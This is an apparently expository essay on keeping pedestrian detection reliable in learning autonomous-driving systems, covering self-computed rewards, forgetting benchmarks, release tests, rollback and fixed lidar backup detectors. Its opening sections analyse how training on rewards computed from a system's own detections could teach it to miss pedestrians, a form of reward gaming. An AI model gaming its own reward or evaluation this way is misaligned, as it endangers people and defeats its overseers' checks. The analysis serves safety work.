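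The path is easiest to see in the gradient. Let $\tau$ be a drive, including the actions the system chose, and let $R(\tau,\theta)$ be its measured reward, which depends on the weights $\theta$ because the detector helps to compute it. The gradient of the average reward $J$ is

$$\nabla J = E\big[R\,\nabla \log p_\theta(\tau)\big] + E\big[\nabla_\theta R(\tau,\theta)\big]$$

The first term makes well-rewarded actions more likely. The second changes how the system scores the same drive, which directly pushes the system towards blindness.

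Ordinary reinforcement learning treats each reward as a fixed number and leaves out the second term, which weakens the argument considerably. Training then fails to correct the detector when it misses pedestrians, and it may teach the car not to brake for people it detects only faintly, but it does not directly reward the detector for missing pedestrians.

The push can also return if developers pass gradients through the reward calculation, or if the model writes out its detections as part of its sampled output. In the second case, the detections count as actions, so the first term changes them too. *AutoDrive-P³* (2026), which trains perception, prediction and planning together with reinforcement learning, guards against this with a separate reward for accurate detection that penalises both missed and invented objects.

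Choosing between finished versions by their measured reward has the same effect, even if every version was trained safely. In the trip example, the version that detects no pedestrians scores only 0.02 points more per trip on average. If traffic makes the reward vary with a standard deviation of 1 point per trip, this difference reaches two standard errors after about 20,000 trips with each version. A large simulation could therefore reveal the difference, though a small road test would not.

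### Where the collision signal comes from

In most published driving research, the car's own detector does not determine the penalty. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) finds that collision penalties are among the most common reward terms in work with the CARLA simulator. The signal for these penalties can come from the simulator's own record. In *Threat-guided Policy-aware Scene Perturbation for Safe Autonomous Driving with Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the GPUDrive simulator likewise reports to the training program at every step whether a car has hit a vehicle or another object. One reward function that Knox and colleagues reviewed subtracts 100 points for hitting a vehicle or pedestrian and 50 for hitting anything else. A simulator records what the car hit, whereas a crash sensor on a real car registers only the impact.

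Simulations built from road recordings are less independent. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes a system for generating driving scenes that uses fleet recordings in which cloud software labels the objects automatically. If a developer rebuilds a street from labels like these and the software missed a pedestrian, a simulated car can drive through that spot without penalty. Training the car does not change the labelling software, so the error stays the same size unless the developer retrains that software on the car's output.

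Learned world models come closer to computing rewards from the system's own perception, because one network both predicts the future and supplies the evidence used to score it. *A Survey* (2025) describes Vista, a model that evaluates possible manoeuvres using its own simulations of their outcomes. *DreamerAD* (2026) trains a driving policy inside a learned world model, with a learned reward.

These models can fail to predict a crash. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested Vista and a similar model, GEM, on dashcam clips recorded shortly before real accidents, and the models often predicted a future without a collision. The researchers attribute this to driving datasets in which nearly every dangerous moment ends safely. They trained their own model on a mixture of ordinary driving and accident videos, including 6,194 clips of crashes, and report that it predicts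 collisions more faithfully. They also tested it on recordings from a research van, in which a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart crossed the van's path.

No reward had changed Vista or GEM, so this is not reward-driven drift. But a policy trained on such generated futures would lose little reward for driving into danger, even if its own detector were perfect.

Among fleet operators, Waymo gives the most detail. It searches for poor driving automatically, using a separate evaluation model called the Critic. Waymo warns that without a robust Critic, the driving model risks "grading its own homework". The company also uses feedback from riders and communities, which could include a complaint about a close pass that no model had detected.

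However, the Critic is not fully independent. Waymo says it adapted the driving model, the simulator and the Critic from one foundation model, so all three could have inherited the same blind spots, even if training one never changes the others. Waymo does not say whether the Critic stays fixed while the driving model trains.

### Whether training can reach the detector

The argument also doesn't apply if developers prevent the reward from updating the perception weights. *Long-Horizon Consistent and Interaction-Aware World Models for Multi-Style End-to-End Driving* (2026) mentions two driving methods that do this. GRI trains an image encoder on other tasks and then freezes it. Roach first trains an agent that receives a top-down map of the true surroundings, then uses it to help train a second agent that drives from sensors.

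Developers can let the car's perception keep learning and compute the penalties with a frozen copy of the detector. The penalty then still applies when the learning detector misses a person, as long as the frozen copy detects them.

A frozen copy can have high average recall and still miss an entire group of people. If it misses a random 10% of pedestrians, $r$ is 0.9 in the formula above, and detecting people still earns far more than missing them. But if it never recognises people in wheelchairs, $r$ is 0 for that group, and the car gains a little by missing them. The reward should therefore come from a source that makes different mistakes, such as another type of sensor or human review.

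### Collision penalties that are too small

Even a collision signal that is independent of the system's own perception protects people only if the penalty is large enough. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten in detail. For nine of those, they could compare the reward for staying parked with the reward for a drive that goes well until it crashes halfway. Seven of the nine reward functions scored the drive that crashed higher.

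They then asked how often a car could crash before its reward function ranked driving below staying parked. They call this the indifference point. With $G$ for the total reward of a drive and $p$ for the share of drives that succeed, it satisfies

$$G_{parked} = p\,G_{success} + (1-p)\,G_{crash}$$

Even the strictest of the nine reward functions would favor driving over parking for a car with 2,000 times the roughly estimated crash rate of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver.

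The trip example fails the same test. A successful trip earns 10 points, a collision scores −990, and a parked car earns 0, which gives $p = 0.99$. With a 1,000-point penalty, a car that collides once in 100 trips therefore scores no worse on average than one that stays parked. Lowering that limit to one collision in a million trips would require a penalty of about 10 million points.

More recent work still uses small penalties. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives simulated drivers 1 point for reaching their goal and takes away 0.75 for a collision, after which they may continue. A driver that collides once and still reaches its goal earns 0.25 points, which is more than a driver that never sets off. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that a beginner facing a heavy penalty may learn to stay still. They therefore suggest starting with a low penalty and raising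 it to its true value as the driving improves.

### No known case on the road

No real driving system is publicly known to have learned to miss pedestrians because its reward was computed from its own detections. Everitt and colleagues describe their GPS example as hypothetical. Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the papers they reviewed, perhaps because researchers had tuned the rewards by trial and error until the cars behaved acceptably. All eight groups that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had used trial and error.

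The lack of known cases is only weak reassurance, because a system that failed this way would still earn a good measured reward. Published evidence suggests the failure is unlikely in an ordinary simulator and more plausible where learned models score real or imagined drives, especially for close passes. Researchers could test this directly with few resources by training two copies of the same driving network in CARLA, penalising one based on the simulator's record and the other based on its own detections, and then comparing how many pedestrians each detects. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

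## Checking an updated driving system against the one in service

Missing labels, overwritten weights, self-labelling and reward can all make a detector worse at finding pedestrians. To catch this loss before release, developers have to compare the update with the deployed checkpoint, the version now in service. Experiments on forgetting often compare the network with itself just after it learned each task, which can miss a loss that matters on the road.

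### A benchmark for updated planners

*ContinualDrive* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built around the deployed checkpoint. It tests planners but not perception. Each planner receives a list of tracked road users, a map and a route, and outputs a path for the car. The benchmark simulates the stream of updates offline by dividing nuPlan, a public collection of real driving logs, into groups and training on one group after another. The results therefore do not show how much a detector would forget, but the method of judging an update also applies to detectors.

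The seven groups are named after driving situations: crossing an intersection, following another vehicle, high sideways acceleration, driving near several vehicles, waiting for a pedestrian, pick-up and drop-off areas, and standing in traffic. An eighth group, high-speed driving, is used only for testing.

The group names are misleading because in five of the seven groups, fewer than 5% of the training samples show the situation in the name. The group named for waiting pedestrians has 72,811 training samples, but only 3.69% of them, about 2,700, carry that label in nuPlan, and none of the group's eight simulated test drives has it. A score for this group therefore provides almost no evidence about how a planner handles pedestrians. Li, Mao and colleagues warn that all group results describe mixtures of situations, not single driving skills.

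The researchers tested two planners. PlanTF predicts the path a human driver would take, and the researchers trained its "deployed" version themselves. Diffusion Planner generates a path by removing noise step by step, and for this planner they started from the published weights. They updated each planner in four ways.

- Full fine-tuning changes all the weights.
- Adapter training freezes the planner and trains small added layers, which amount to 1.62% of PlanTF's weights and 0.61% of Diffusion Planner's.
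- Replay trains the same adapters and mixes in up to 512 stored samples from each earlier group.
- Gradient projection trains the adapters but removes the part of each step that would change their response to earlier inputs.

Projection works because a layer with weights $W$ turns an input $x$ into $Wx$, so a weight change $\Delta W$ alters the output by $\Delta W x$. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the earlier inputs, the method replaces the gradient $G$ with

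$$G' = G\,(I - UU^\top)$$

which has no effect on any of those inputs. In practice the optimiser rescales the gradient afterwards, and in one run the researchers traced, about 10% of the update to one set of adapter weights leaked back into the protected directions.

### Scores before and after the updates

The benchmark uses open-loop and closed-loop tests. In an open-loop test, the planner proposes a path at a recorded moment, and its error is the average distance from the path the human driver took. The proposed path does not affect what happens next. In a closed-loop test, a simulated car follows the planner's paths for 20 seconds, so an early mistake changes the situation the planner faces later. A drive passes if the car causes no collision, stays on the drivable area, travels in the right direction, and makes at least a fifth of the expected progress.

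The table gives the closed-loop score (higher is better) after all seven updates in the main run. It also shows how many of the 56 test drives the deployed version passed and the updated one failed ("lost"), and how many went the other way ("gained").

| Update method | PlanTF score | Drives lost / gained | Diffusion Planner score | Drives lost / gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (deployed version) | 0.528 | 32 passed | 0.823 | 48 passed |
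| Full fine-tuning | 0.258 | 19 / 4 | 0.538 | 14 / 3 |
| Adapters | 0.378 | 12 / 4 | 0.318 | 28 / 2 |
| Adapters with replay | 0.454 | 9 / 5 | 0.828 | 1 / 2 |
| Adapters with projection | 0.406 | 9 / 3 | 0.832 | 1 / 3 |

Freezing the original planner and training only small adapters gave little protection. Diffusion Planner did worse this way than with full fine-tuning. It recovered with replay or projection, but PlanTF's performance still ended lower with either method.

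Li, Mao and colleagues repeated the experiment with another random seed and with the groups in reverse order, which made 24 runs. For each run they calculated 95% intervals for the change from the deployed version in the closed-loop score and in the pass rate, once with road users replaying their recorded movements and once with vehicles that react. None of these 96 intervals lay entirely above zero, so Diffusion Planner's 0.828 with replay is not evidence of an improvement on 0.823.

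The test was too small to rule out modest gains. With 56 drives, it had an 80% chance of detecting a change only if the change was at least about 0.17 for PlanTF or 0.14 for Diffusion Planner. The researchers therefore tested the final versions from the main run on 630 drives, and all scored below their deployed versions. They give no uncertainty intervals for this larger test. Diffusion Planner scored 0.820 with replay and 0.829 with projection, down from 0.851 before the updates. In further runs with another kind of small added layer, four ended with a score above the deployed version's, by at most 0.022.

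Training on all seven groups at once recovered much of the loss. PlanTF reached 0.480 with full fine-tuning and Diffusion Planner 0.822 with adapters, but neither beat its deployed version. So forgetting between groups explains much of the damage, but not why the new data did not improve either planner.

### What backward transfer leaves out

The final PlanTF planners scored 0.135 below the deployed one, but a team relying on backward transfer would conclude that PlanTF had forgotten nothing measurable. Backward transfer is the average change in score since the planner learned each earlier group, and it was −0.007 over 12 runs, with an interval from −0.096 to +0.086.

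A short identity explains the gap. As before, let $R_{i,j}$ be the score on group $j$ after training on group $i$, with $T$ groups in all, and let $R_{0,j}$ be the deployed version's score. Adding and subtracting $R_{j,j}$ splits the total change in two:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}(R_{T,j}-R_{0,j}) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}(R_{j,j}-R_{0,j}) + \frac{T-1}{T}\,BWT$$

For PlanTF, the first term on the right was −0.130 and the second was 6/7 × (−0.007), or −0.006. Almost all of the loss was present as soon as the planner finished learning each group, and backward transfer measures only changes after that point.

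Suppose a deployed detector finds 90% of pedestrians at night. Updates on daytime data lower this to 80%, training on night images then raises it to 82%, and it stays there. Backward transfer, which measures the change since training on the night images, is zero, although the car now misses 18% of pedestrians at night instead of 10%.

In the main run, between 44% and 93% of PlanTF's loss up to that point came from the first update, depending on the method. Replay and projection protected only groups that the planner had learned during the stream, so they had no effect on this update. A developer who still has the original training data could replay that too, but the experiment did not include this.

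A second problem was that averages hid changes in individual test drives. The 12 PlanTF runs gave 576 pairs of results, each from one test drive just after its group's update and again at the end. PlanTF lost 116 passes and gained 117, so the net change was only one pass even though 233 outcomes changed. Some of this is chance, since two runs that differed only in their random seed disagreed on 4 to 13 of the 56 test drives. A team should therefore compare the number of lost passes with the number it gets from retraining with another seed.

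### Tests that would approve a worse planner

Open-loop error was a poor guide to whether an update was safe to release. The updated planner had a smaller open-loop error than the deployed version in 6 of the 12 PlanTF runs, but a worse closed-loop score in all 12. A rule that released any planner with a smaller open-loop error would have approved those six.

Recall on recorded images is also an open-loop measure, so it doesn't account for how the car's actions change what it sees next. A car that detects a pedestrian late brakes late, and its cameras then capture images that no recording contains. Open-loop tests are still useful for detecting a collapse. Li, Mao and colleagues found that these tests flagged all four Diffusion Planner runs that failed badly.

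The order of updates mattered more than the random seed. Training Diffusion Planner's adapters on the group named for standing in traffic badly damaged its driving wherever that update fell in the order, but the next update mostly repaired the damage. The final score was 0.318 when this group came last and 0.776 when the groups were in reverse order. A system can therefore finish with a good score even if an intermediate version would have been dangerous on the road, and in a real stream of updates developers may release any version.

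Replay and projection limited forgetting on Diffusion Planner's seven training groups, but the planner got worse at high-speed driving, a group the stream never used for training. Its open-loop error there rose from 4.7 metres to 7.9 with replay and 7.2 with projection. More than half of the rise came with the first update, when the researchers also switched from averaged weights to ordinary ones, so forgetting may not be the only cause. For a pedestrian detector, a comparable group might be people in wheelchairs, if they were included in the tests after every update but not in the training data for any of them.

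### A new perception model with an old planner

*ContinualDrive* changes the planner but not its inputs. Developers may also do the reverse, because retraining perception on labelled images is easier than retraining and revalidating a driving policy. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an end-to-end system gets a new perception model but keeps its old planner.

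The planner in such a system takes embeddings as input, so a perception update can cause errors in it, just as it can in a fixed reward function. If the new model swaps the embeddings for pedestrians and parked cars, the old planner treats a pedestrian as a parked car.

The study covers seven changes to perception. Two are small: new random starting weights and a slightly different type of network. Three change the sensors: cameras without lidar, lidar without cameras, and six cameras in new positions instead of four. In the other two, perception was trained on real streets from the nuScenes dataset, while the planner drove in the CARLA simulator.

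The researchers measured driving for three of the seven changes to perception, on a route of about 300 metres with a right turn into dense traffic. The driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations. With perception unchanged, the score was 98.6.

| Change to perception | No repair | Planner retrained | Planner fine-tuned | Linear stitching | Convolutional stitching |
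|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New random starting weights | 34.9 | 99.1 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 98.5 |
| Six cameras instead of four | 15.3 | 97.6 | 98.0 | 43.8 | 91.2 |
| Real streets instead of simulated ones | 34.8 | 35.1 | 31.4 | 35.6 | 89.9 |

The first row matters most for release testing. The new perception model had the same design and training data as the old one and mapped its surroundings almost as accurately, with a mean intersection-over-union of 0.586 against 0.593, so a team that tested perception alone would have seen nothing wrong. But when the new model was used with the old planner, the car completed only 54% of the route on average.

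Stitching repairs the connection by translating the new embeddings into the old ones and leaves both models unchanged. The linear version fits a matrix $A$ and an offset $b$ to 2,048 pairs of embeddings, in which the old model's $z_1$ and the new model's $z_2$ describe the same moment:

$$\min_{A,\,b}\;\sum_i \lVert A z_2^{(i)} + b - z_1^{(i)}\rVert^2$$

If the new model had only swapped two numbers, the solution would be a matrix that swaps them back. The convolutional version is a small trainable layer that mixes 32 channels at each position of the feature map. Training passes the layer's output for labelled scenes through the old model's frozen decoder and compares the resulting map with the labels. For the change of cameras, training this layer took 0.91 hours, while retraining the planner took 22.18 hours and 70,000 steps of simulated driving.

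The result for real streets calls for more caution. The perception model from nuScenes mapped CARLA scenes poorly, scoring 0.178 even with its own decoder. Convolutional stitching raised the score to 0.499, so the layer did more than translate embeddings. The layer was trained on labelled CARLA scenes, while the retrained planner learned by driving with the poor features. Fine-tuning the perception model on the same labels would have been a fairer comparison, but the study does not include it.

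The study has no separate score for pedestrians, and its test route involves merging with cars. A stitcher could easily lose information about pedestrians, because the linear version minimises an average error. If 1% of scenes contain a pedestrian, only about 20 of the 2,048 pairs do, and the fit can lower the average error by doing worse on those pairs. A stitched system therefore needs the same release test as any other update.

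### Negative flips

The lost test drives in the planner benchmark are examples of negative flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) turns the number of flips into a rate. For $N$ cases with correct labels $y_i$, the negative flip rate is

$$NFR = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big(\hat y_i^{\,new}\neq y_i,\ \hat y_i^{\,old}=y_i\big)$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. For pedestrian detection, each case is one labelled person, and the model is right if it outputs a matching box above the car's confidence threshold.

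Suppose the old detector finds 900 of 1,000 pedestrians and the new one finds 910. Recall has risen by one percentage point, but the new detector may have found 40 people the old one missed and missed 30 the old one found. Those 30 amount to a negative flip rate of 3%. The update is probably an improvement if they are scattered at random among distant, half-hidden figures, but not if most of them are children close to the car.

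According to *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023), retraining a classifier on a larger dataset can improve its accuracy and still cause many negative flips, which are inputs the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. The paper's remedy is to use weights between the old model's and the new one's.

The negative flip rate ignores anyone whom both versions miss, so developers need a minimum recall as well as a limit on flips.

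### A release test for pedestrian detection

With these pieces, a developer could test each new detector as follows.

1. Before training starts, testers set aside recordings from drives that contribute nothing to the training data. People, not a detector, label every pedestrian in them.
2. The testers sort the pedestrians by light (day or night), distance (under 20 metres, 20 to 50, or beyond) and occlusion (fully visible, up to 35% hidden, or 35% to 80% hidden). This gives 18 groups.
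3. They run the deployed version and the candidate on the same recordings, each at the confidence threshold it uses in the car, and count how many pedestrians each finds and how many false alarms it raises.
4. In each group, they reject the candidate unless the data rule out a loss of recall above a fixed limit, such as half a percentage point.
5. They look at every negative flip among nearby pedestrians. At 50 km/h, a car that starts braking after half a second and slows by 7 metres per second each second needs about 21 metres to stop, so it has almost no time to recover from a miss at that distance.
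6. The candidate drives in closed-loop simulation with exactly the planner it will have on the road.

The fourth step puts the burden of proof on the candidate. A common mistake is to approve an update because a test found no significant loss, which rewards a small test set. Let $b$ be the number of negative flips and $c$ the number of positive ones among $n$ pedestrians. The upper end of a 95% interval for the loss is roughly

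$$\frac{b-c}{n}+\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose that, among 5,000 pedestrians, the candidate misses 30 that the system in service detects (negative flips) and detects 25 that the system in service misses (positive flips). The measured loss is 0.1 percentage points and the upper end of its confidence interval is 0.39, so the candidate passes. With 6 negative and 5 positive flips among 1,000 pedestrians, the measured loss is the same, but the upper end is 0.75, and the candidate fails because the sample is too small.

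Even if each update stays within its loss limit, the losses can add up. If every release lowers recall by 0.4 points, ten releases take it from 99% to 95%, and the car misses five times as many people. Testers should therefore also compare each candidate with a fixed reference, such as the best version so far. Li, Mao and colleagues similarly measure all seven updates against the same starting version.

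### How many pedestrians the test needs

The required number depends on how small a loss the testers want to detect. Suppose the deployed version finds 99% of pedestrians and the candidate 98%, which doubles the number of misses. If the testers try each version on a different random sample, the number of pedestrians per version is

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

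The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With $p_1 = 0.99$ and $p_2 = 0.98$, the required sample is (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 pedestrians for each version.

Testing both versions on the same pedestrians can considerably reduce the number needed, because differences in difficulty between pedestrians cancel out. Most people are easy to detect and both versions find them, while a few are so hard that both miss them. Neither group helps to tell the versions apart, so the comparison depends only on the flips, the pedestrians that one version finds and the other misses. If the versions were equally good, each flip would be as likely to be negative (only the old version finds the pedestrian) as positive (only the new one does). McNemar's test gives the probability that equally good versions would produce a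 split at least as uneven as the one observed. With 12 negative flips and 2 positive ones, that probability is about 1.3%, which is good evidence of a loss.

The table shows how many pedestrians a paired test needs to detect the same fall from 99% to 98%.

| Negative flips | Positive flips | Pedestrians needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 0% | about 800 |
| 1.2% | 0.2% | about 1,100 |
| 1.98% | 0.98% | about 2,300 |

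In the last row, the two versions miss people independently, so the only benefit of pairing is that it avoids a second sample. An update usually starts from the deployed weights, so its misses should overlap with the old version's, and the true number is probably closer to those in the upper rows.

These numbers are counts of different people, and they apply to each of the 18 groups. Ten consecutive frames of one man crossing a road are not ten independent tests, because a detector that misses him in one frame will probably miss him in the next. Li, Mao and colleagues address a similar problem by resampling whole driving logs to check their main results. At the site of the Tempe crash, where a one-day count found 66 pedestrians, a camera would need about 35 days to record even 2,300 people. Recording that many partly hidden people at night would take far longer, so developers would probably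 have to add staged recordings or simulated scenes.

Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If a harmless update has a 5% chance of failing in each of the 18 groups, and the groups are independent, it fails in at least one about 60% of the time. The testers could retest the failed group on new recordings kept in reserve. Repeating the test on the same recordings until the update passes would defeat the purpose of the test.

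### Going back to an earlier version

The checks will miss some losses, and the developer then needs to restore the old version quickly. The stitching results show that restoring only the old detector may not be enough, because a planner that has since changed may misread the old embeddings just as an old planner misreads new ones. A rollback therefore has to restore the perception weights, planner, stitching layer, normalisation statistics and confidence threshold together, in the versions the testers approved.

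*Multiversion Hindsight Logging for Continuous Training* (Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2023) uses an invented example to illustrate the problem of choosing which version to restore. The example's numbers are not evidence about real detectors. Alice, an engineer, fine-tunes a car's detector on new batches of images, concentrating on roundabouts. The detector's overall F1 score stays near 0.70 all summer. Then a colleague reports that the new versions fail to detect pedestrians, for which Alice had never recorded a separate score.

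Alice uses FlorDB, the system that the paper presents, to load the saved weights of earlier versions and calculate the missing pedestrian F1 score for each. The score was between 0.52 and 0.56 in late June and had fallen below 0.25 by late August. She can go back to the last version that still detected pedestrians as well as before, and set an alert for the future. This works only because the system had kept the weights and code of every version, since a developer who keeps just the latest weights can discover the loss but cannot undo it.

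Alice could set her alert anywhere between 0.25 and 0.5, but real scores would allow a narrower range. If people labeled 500 randomly chosen pedestrians from the fleet's recordings each day, a detector with 99% recall would miss about five a day on average. An alert set at 12 or more misses would go off by chance about twice a year. If recall fell to 97%, the alert would go off on about four days out of five, so the developer would usually learn of the loss within a day or two.

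## Fixed backup detectors and the rules on learning in operation

A release test can miss a loss of pedestrian detection, and the developer then needs time to notice it and restore the old version. Until then, the car needs another way to stop for people it no longer detects. One option is a second detector that never learns. Regulators can also restrict how the first detector learns in operation.

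### The Simplex design

The best-known design for such a backup began as a way to make software upgrades safe. In 1995, the usual way to make a critical system reliable was to run the same program on several computers and take a majority vote. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, pointed out that voting makes upgrades either useless or dangerous. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, those still running the old program outvote the upgraded ones. If they upgrade the majority and the new program has a bug, the system fails.

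In their alternative, the Simplex architecture, a capable but unverified component normally runs the system. A simpler component, whose behaviour engineers can verify, runs alongside it, and a fixed rule determines when the simpler one takes over. The two components can produce different outputs as long as both meet the safety requirement. For example, an airliner's oxygen masks are a much poorer air supply than its pressurised cabin, but both keep the passengers alive.

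*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) applies the design to learned components. It aims to let a learned component act only while its safety conditions hold, without having to verify the component itself. *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (2024) applies the design to a controller that keeps learning in service. A verified "teacher" takes over when this controller, the "student", becomes unsafe, and also corrects what the student has learned.

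That system controls motion, which is easier to check than perception. A monitor can compare a measured speed with a physical limit, but it needs its own way of detecting pedestrians to identify one the car has missed.

### A lidar detector with no training

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses Depth Clustering, an older geometric method, as its backup detector. Depth Clustering has no trained weights, so further learning cannot change it.

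A rotating lidar sends out a vertical column of beams. For each pair of neighbouring beams, the method calculates the slope of the line between the two points they hit, from the height difference $\Delta z$ and the horizontal distance $\Delta x$:

$$\alpha = \arctan\frac{\Delta z}{\Delta x}$$

The slope between two points is close to 0° on a flat road and 90° on an upright surface. The method works up the column from the road and marks an obstacle where the slope changes by more than 10°.

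This is simple enough to support a proof. If at least two beams hit an upright obstacle, the slope must rise from 0° to 90° in at most two steps, so at least one step must be 45° or more, far above the threshold. Bansal and colleagues extended the argument to leaning obstacles, obstacles raised off the ground, sloping roads and small measurement errors.

The method always separates obstacles taller than a certain height from the road. That height depends on distance and the lidar's beam angles. With the settings of Waymo's roof lidar, it stayed below half a metre out to 75 metres in the three cases plotted. A standing child is taller than that, but a person lying on the road may not be.

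The method does not classify objects. Bansal and colleagues argue that a car can avoid a collision if it knows which parts of the road are occupied, even if it doesn't know what occupies them. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) simplifies the safe side further by reducing each lidar scan to the distances in three directions. It also keeps camera data out of the safe side, because estimating distance from images is less accurate and interpreting lidar does not necessarily require learning.

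### Limits of the guarantee

The proof holds only under certain conditions, several of which matter for pedestrians.

- Every beam that hits something solid has to return. Fog, rain, smoke and dust can prevent this, as can very reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces.
- At least one beam must hit the road in front of the obstacle. For Waymo's roof lidar this rules out anything within 6.7 metres, so the car needs extra sensors lower down.
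- The proof covers the step that separates obstacles from road. The later steps, which group points and remove noise, are outside it, and a noise filter could discard a real person.
- The guarantee covers obstacles that stand still. It extends to those moving away from the car, but not to a pedestrian walking into its path.

The guarantee also holds only below a maximum speed, at which the car can still stop within the distance at which detection is certain. With $a$ for the braking deceleration, $L$ for the delay before braking and $D$ for the available stopping distance, the limit is

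$$v_{max} = \sqrt{(aL)^2 + 2aD} - aL$$

For the rear of a saloon car, 0.75 metres high, the simulated vehicle's speed limit was 17.71 m/s, or 64 km/h. This implies a guaranteed detection distance of about 21 metres, although the lidar's range was 100 metres.

The limit is somewhat optimistic because it allows only 0.01 seconds of delay. In the same study, the backup's two processing steps together took up to 0.048 seconds, and a real car also has to wait for the next lidar scan and for its brakes to build up pressure. A total delay of 0.4 seconds would lower the limit to 15.0 m/s, or 54 km/h.

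Bad weather lowers the safe speed further. The researchers' rule of thumb is that haze cuts lidar range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth. A range of 10 metres gives a limit of 44 km/h, even with the very short delay. A range of 1 metre is inside the simulated sensor's blind zone, so no speed is safe.

### When the two detectors disagree

In Perception Simplex, the backup looks for obstacles that the learned detector has missed. It applies the brakes if the car and an obstacle could collide before the car can stop, given how fast the obstacle could accelerate. Once the learned detector also registers the obstacle, the backup releases control, even if the car then drives into it. There may be a good reason to hit it, such as hitting a deer to avoid a lorry, and the backup cannot assess that.

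Bansal and colleagues first tested the lidar method on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's public dataset. Of 98,224 labelled vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and unknown objects, 7,565 were beyond the blind zone and posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison found 163 possible misses. The researchers inspected these by hand and rejected all of them, 153 because the reference box was wrong and 10 because the method had split one vehicle into two.

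Zero misses is a strong result, but the test was smaller than the number of objects suggests, because many are the same object in successive frames and all come from 16 scenes. The researchers also judged the doubtful cases themselves. They give no separate count for pedestrians and did not measure false alarms on the real recordings.

They then simulated a car approaching a stopped vehicle that its learned detector had missed. Below 17.71 m/s, the outcomes were the same as when the car braked from the start. Above that speed, the car with the missed detection collided more often.

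A backup that brakes for every nearby object would be unusable in a city. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) reduces unnecessary stops by letting the backup and the learned system exchange information. When the learned system misses an obstacle, the backup can send that obstacle to the planner, which looks for another path for the backup to check. If the backup receives no safe path, the car brakes. The learned system also sends the backup the lane markings it detects. The backup then brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator without braking for those in the next lane, and ignores the rest.

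The table gives results in the CARLA simulator, where each design had ten runs with a stationary obstacle that the learned detector had missed.

| Design | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex, using lane markings | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

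Perception Simplex stopped unnecessarily in nine of ten runs and the newer design in three. The completed runs took about 15 seconds with either backup and 10.5 seconds without one. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, neither backup let the car finish its route, because a run ended once the car stopped. In a separate simulator whose planner could use the backup's warnings, the car got past the obstacle in 29 of 39 runs. These experiments were small and included no other traffic or pedestrians.

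Relying on lane markings is a weakness in a system that keeps learning. The 2026 paper proves that the guarantee against missed obstacles holds as long as the detected lane markings are correct. It treats lane detection as independent of obstacle detection because neither output is calculated from the other. But the learned system in the experiment, TransFuser++, is a single end-to-end network, so one bad update could damage both outputs.

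The paper's own formulas show the cost when both fail. Let $f_1$ be the chance that wrong lane markings make the driving unsafe directly, $f_2$ the chance that an uncorrected missed obstacle does, and $f_3$ the chance that wrong markings mislead the backup. The chance of unsafe driving is then

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{no backup:}&\quad f_1+f_2-f_1f_2\\
\text{Perception Simplex:}&\quad f_1\\
\text{Synergistic Simplex:}&\quad f_1+f_2f_3-f_1f_2f_3
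\end{aligned}$$

With invented values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, these come to 92%, 20% and 56%. Sharing lane markings would remove half the protection in the situation that a bad update to a shared network could create.

### What the backup protects

Within its conditions, a fixed backup limits the damage from distortion. The share of obstacles that both detectors miss cannot exceed the share that the backup misses, however many the learned detector misses. Suppose the backup misses 1% of obstacles and an update raises the learned detector's miss rate from 2% to 20%. If the two detectors miss obstacles independently, the share missed by both rises from 0.02% to 0.2%. If they tend to miss the same obstacles, it can be higher, up to 1%.

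The backup would also have to intervene about ten times as often after such an update. This increase would warn developers of the problem, and they can count interventions across the fleet without labelling any images. When the system trains on reward, a backup that prevents collisions also removes the collision penalty, as a safety driver does, so developers should penalise each intervention as if it were a crash.

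The ceiling applies only to people the learned detector misses entirely. If an update makes the detector label a pedestrian as a plastic bag, a box still covers the right part of the road, so the backup does nothing. Bansal and colleagues list the Tempe crash among the accidents that motivated their design, but Uber's system had detected the woman and misjudged her class and path, so a check for missing obstacles might not have triggered braking.

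The backup also has no information about what people intend to do. A car travelling at the 64 km/h limit takes about 2.4 seconds to stop once it is braking. In that time, a pedestrian standing safely in the next lane can walk more than three metres and end up in front of the car. The rule of only releasing the accelerator for obstacles in the next lane is therefore more suitable for parked cars than for people.

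In *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Pan, Nenchev and colleagues (2026) address some of these gaps with a second lidar mounted low on the front of a test vehicle, where it detects objects close to the car that the roof lidar misses. The backup calculates the strip of road the car's body will sweep through on its planned path, including the extra width in a bend, and checks only for objects in that strip.

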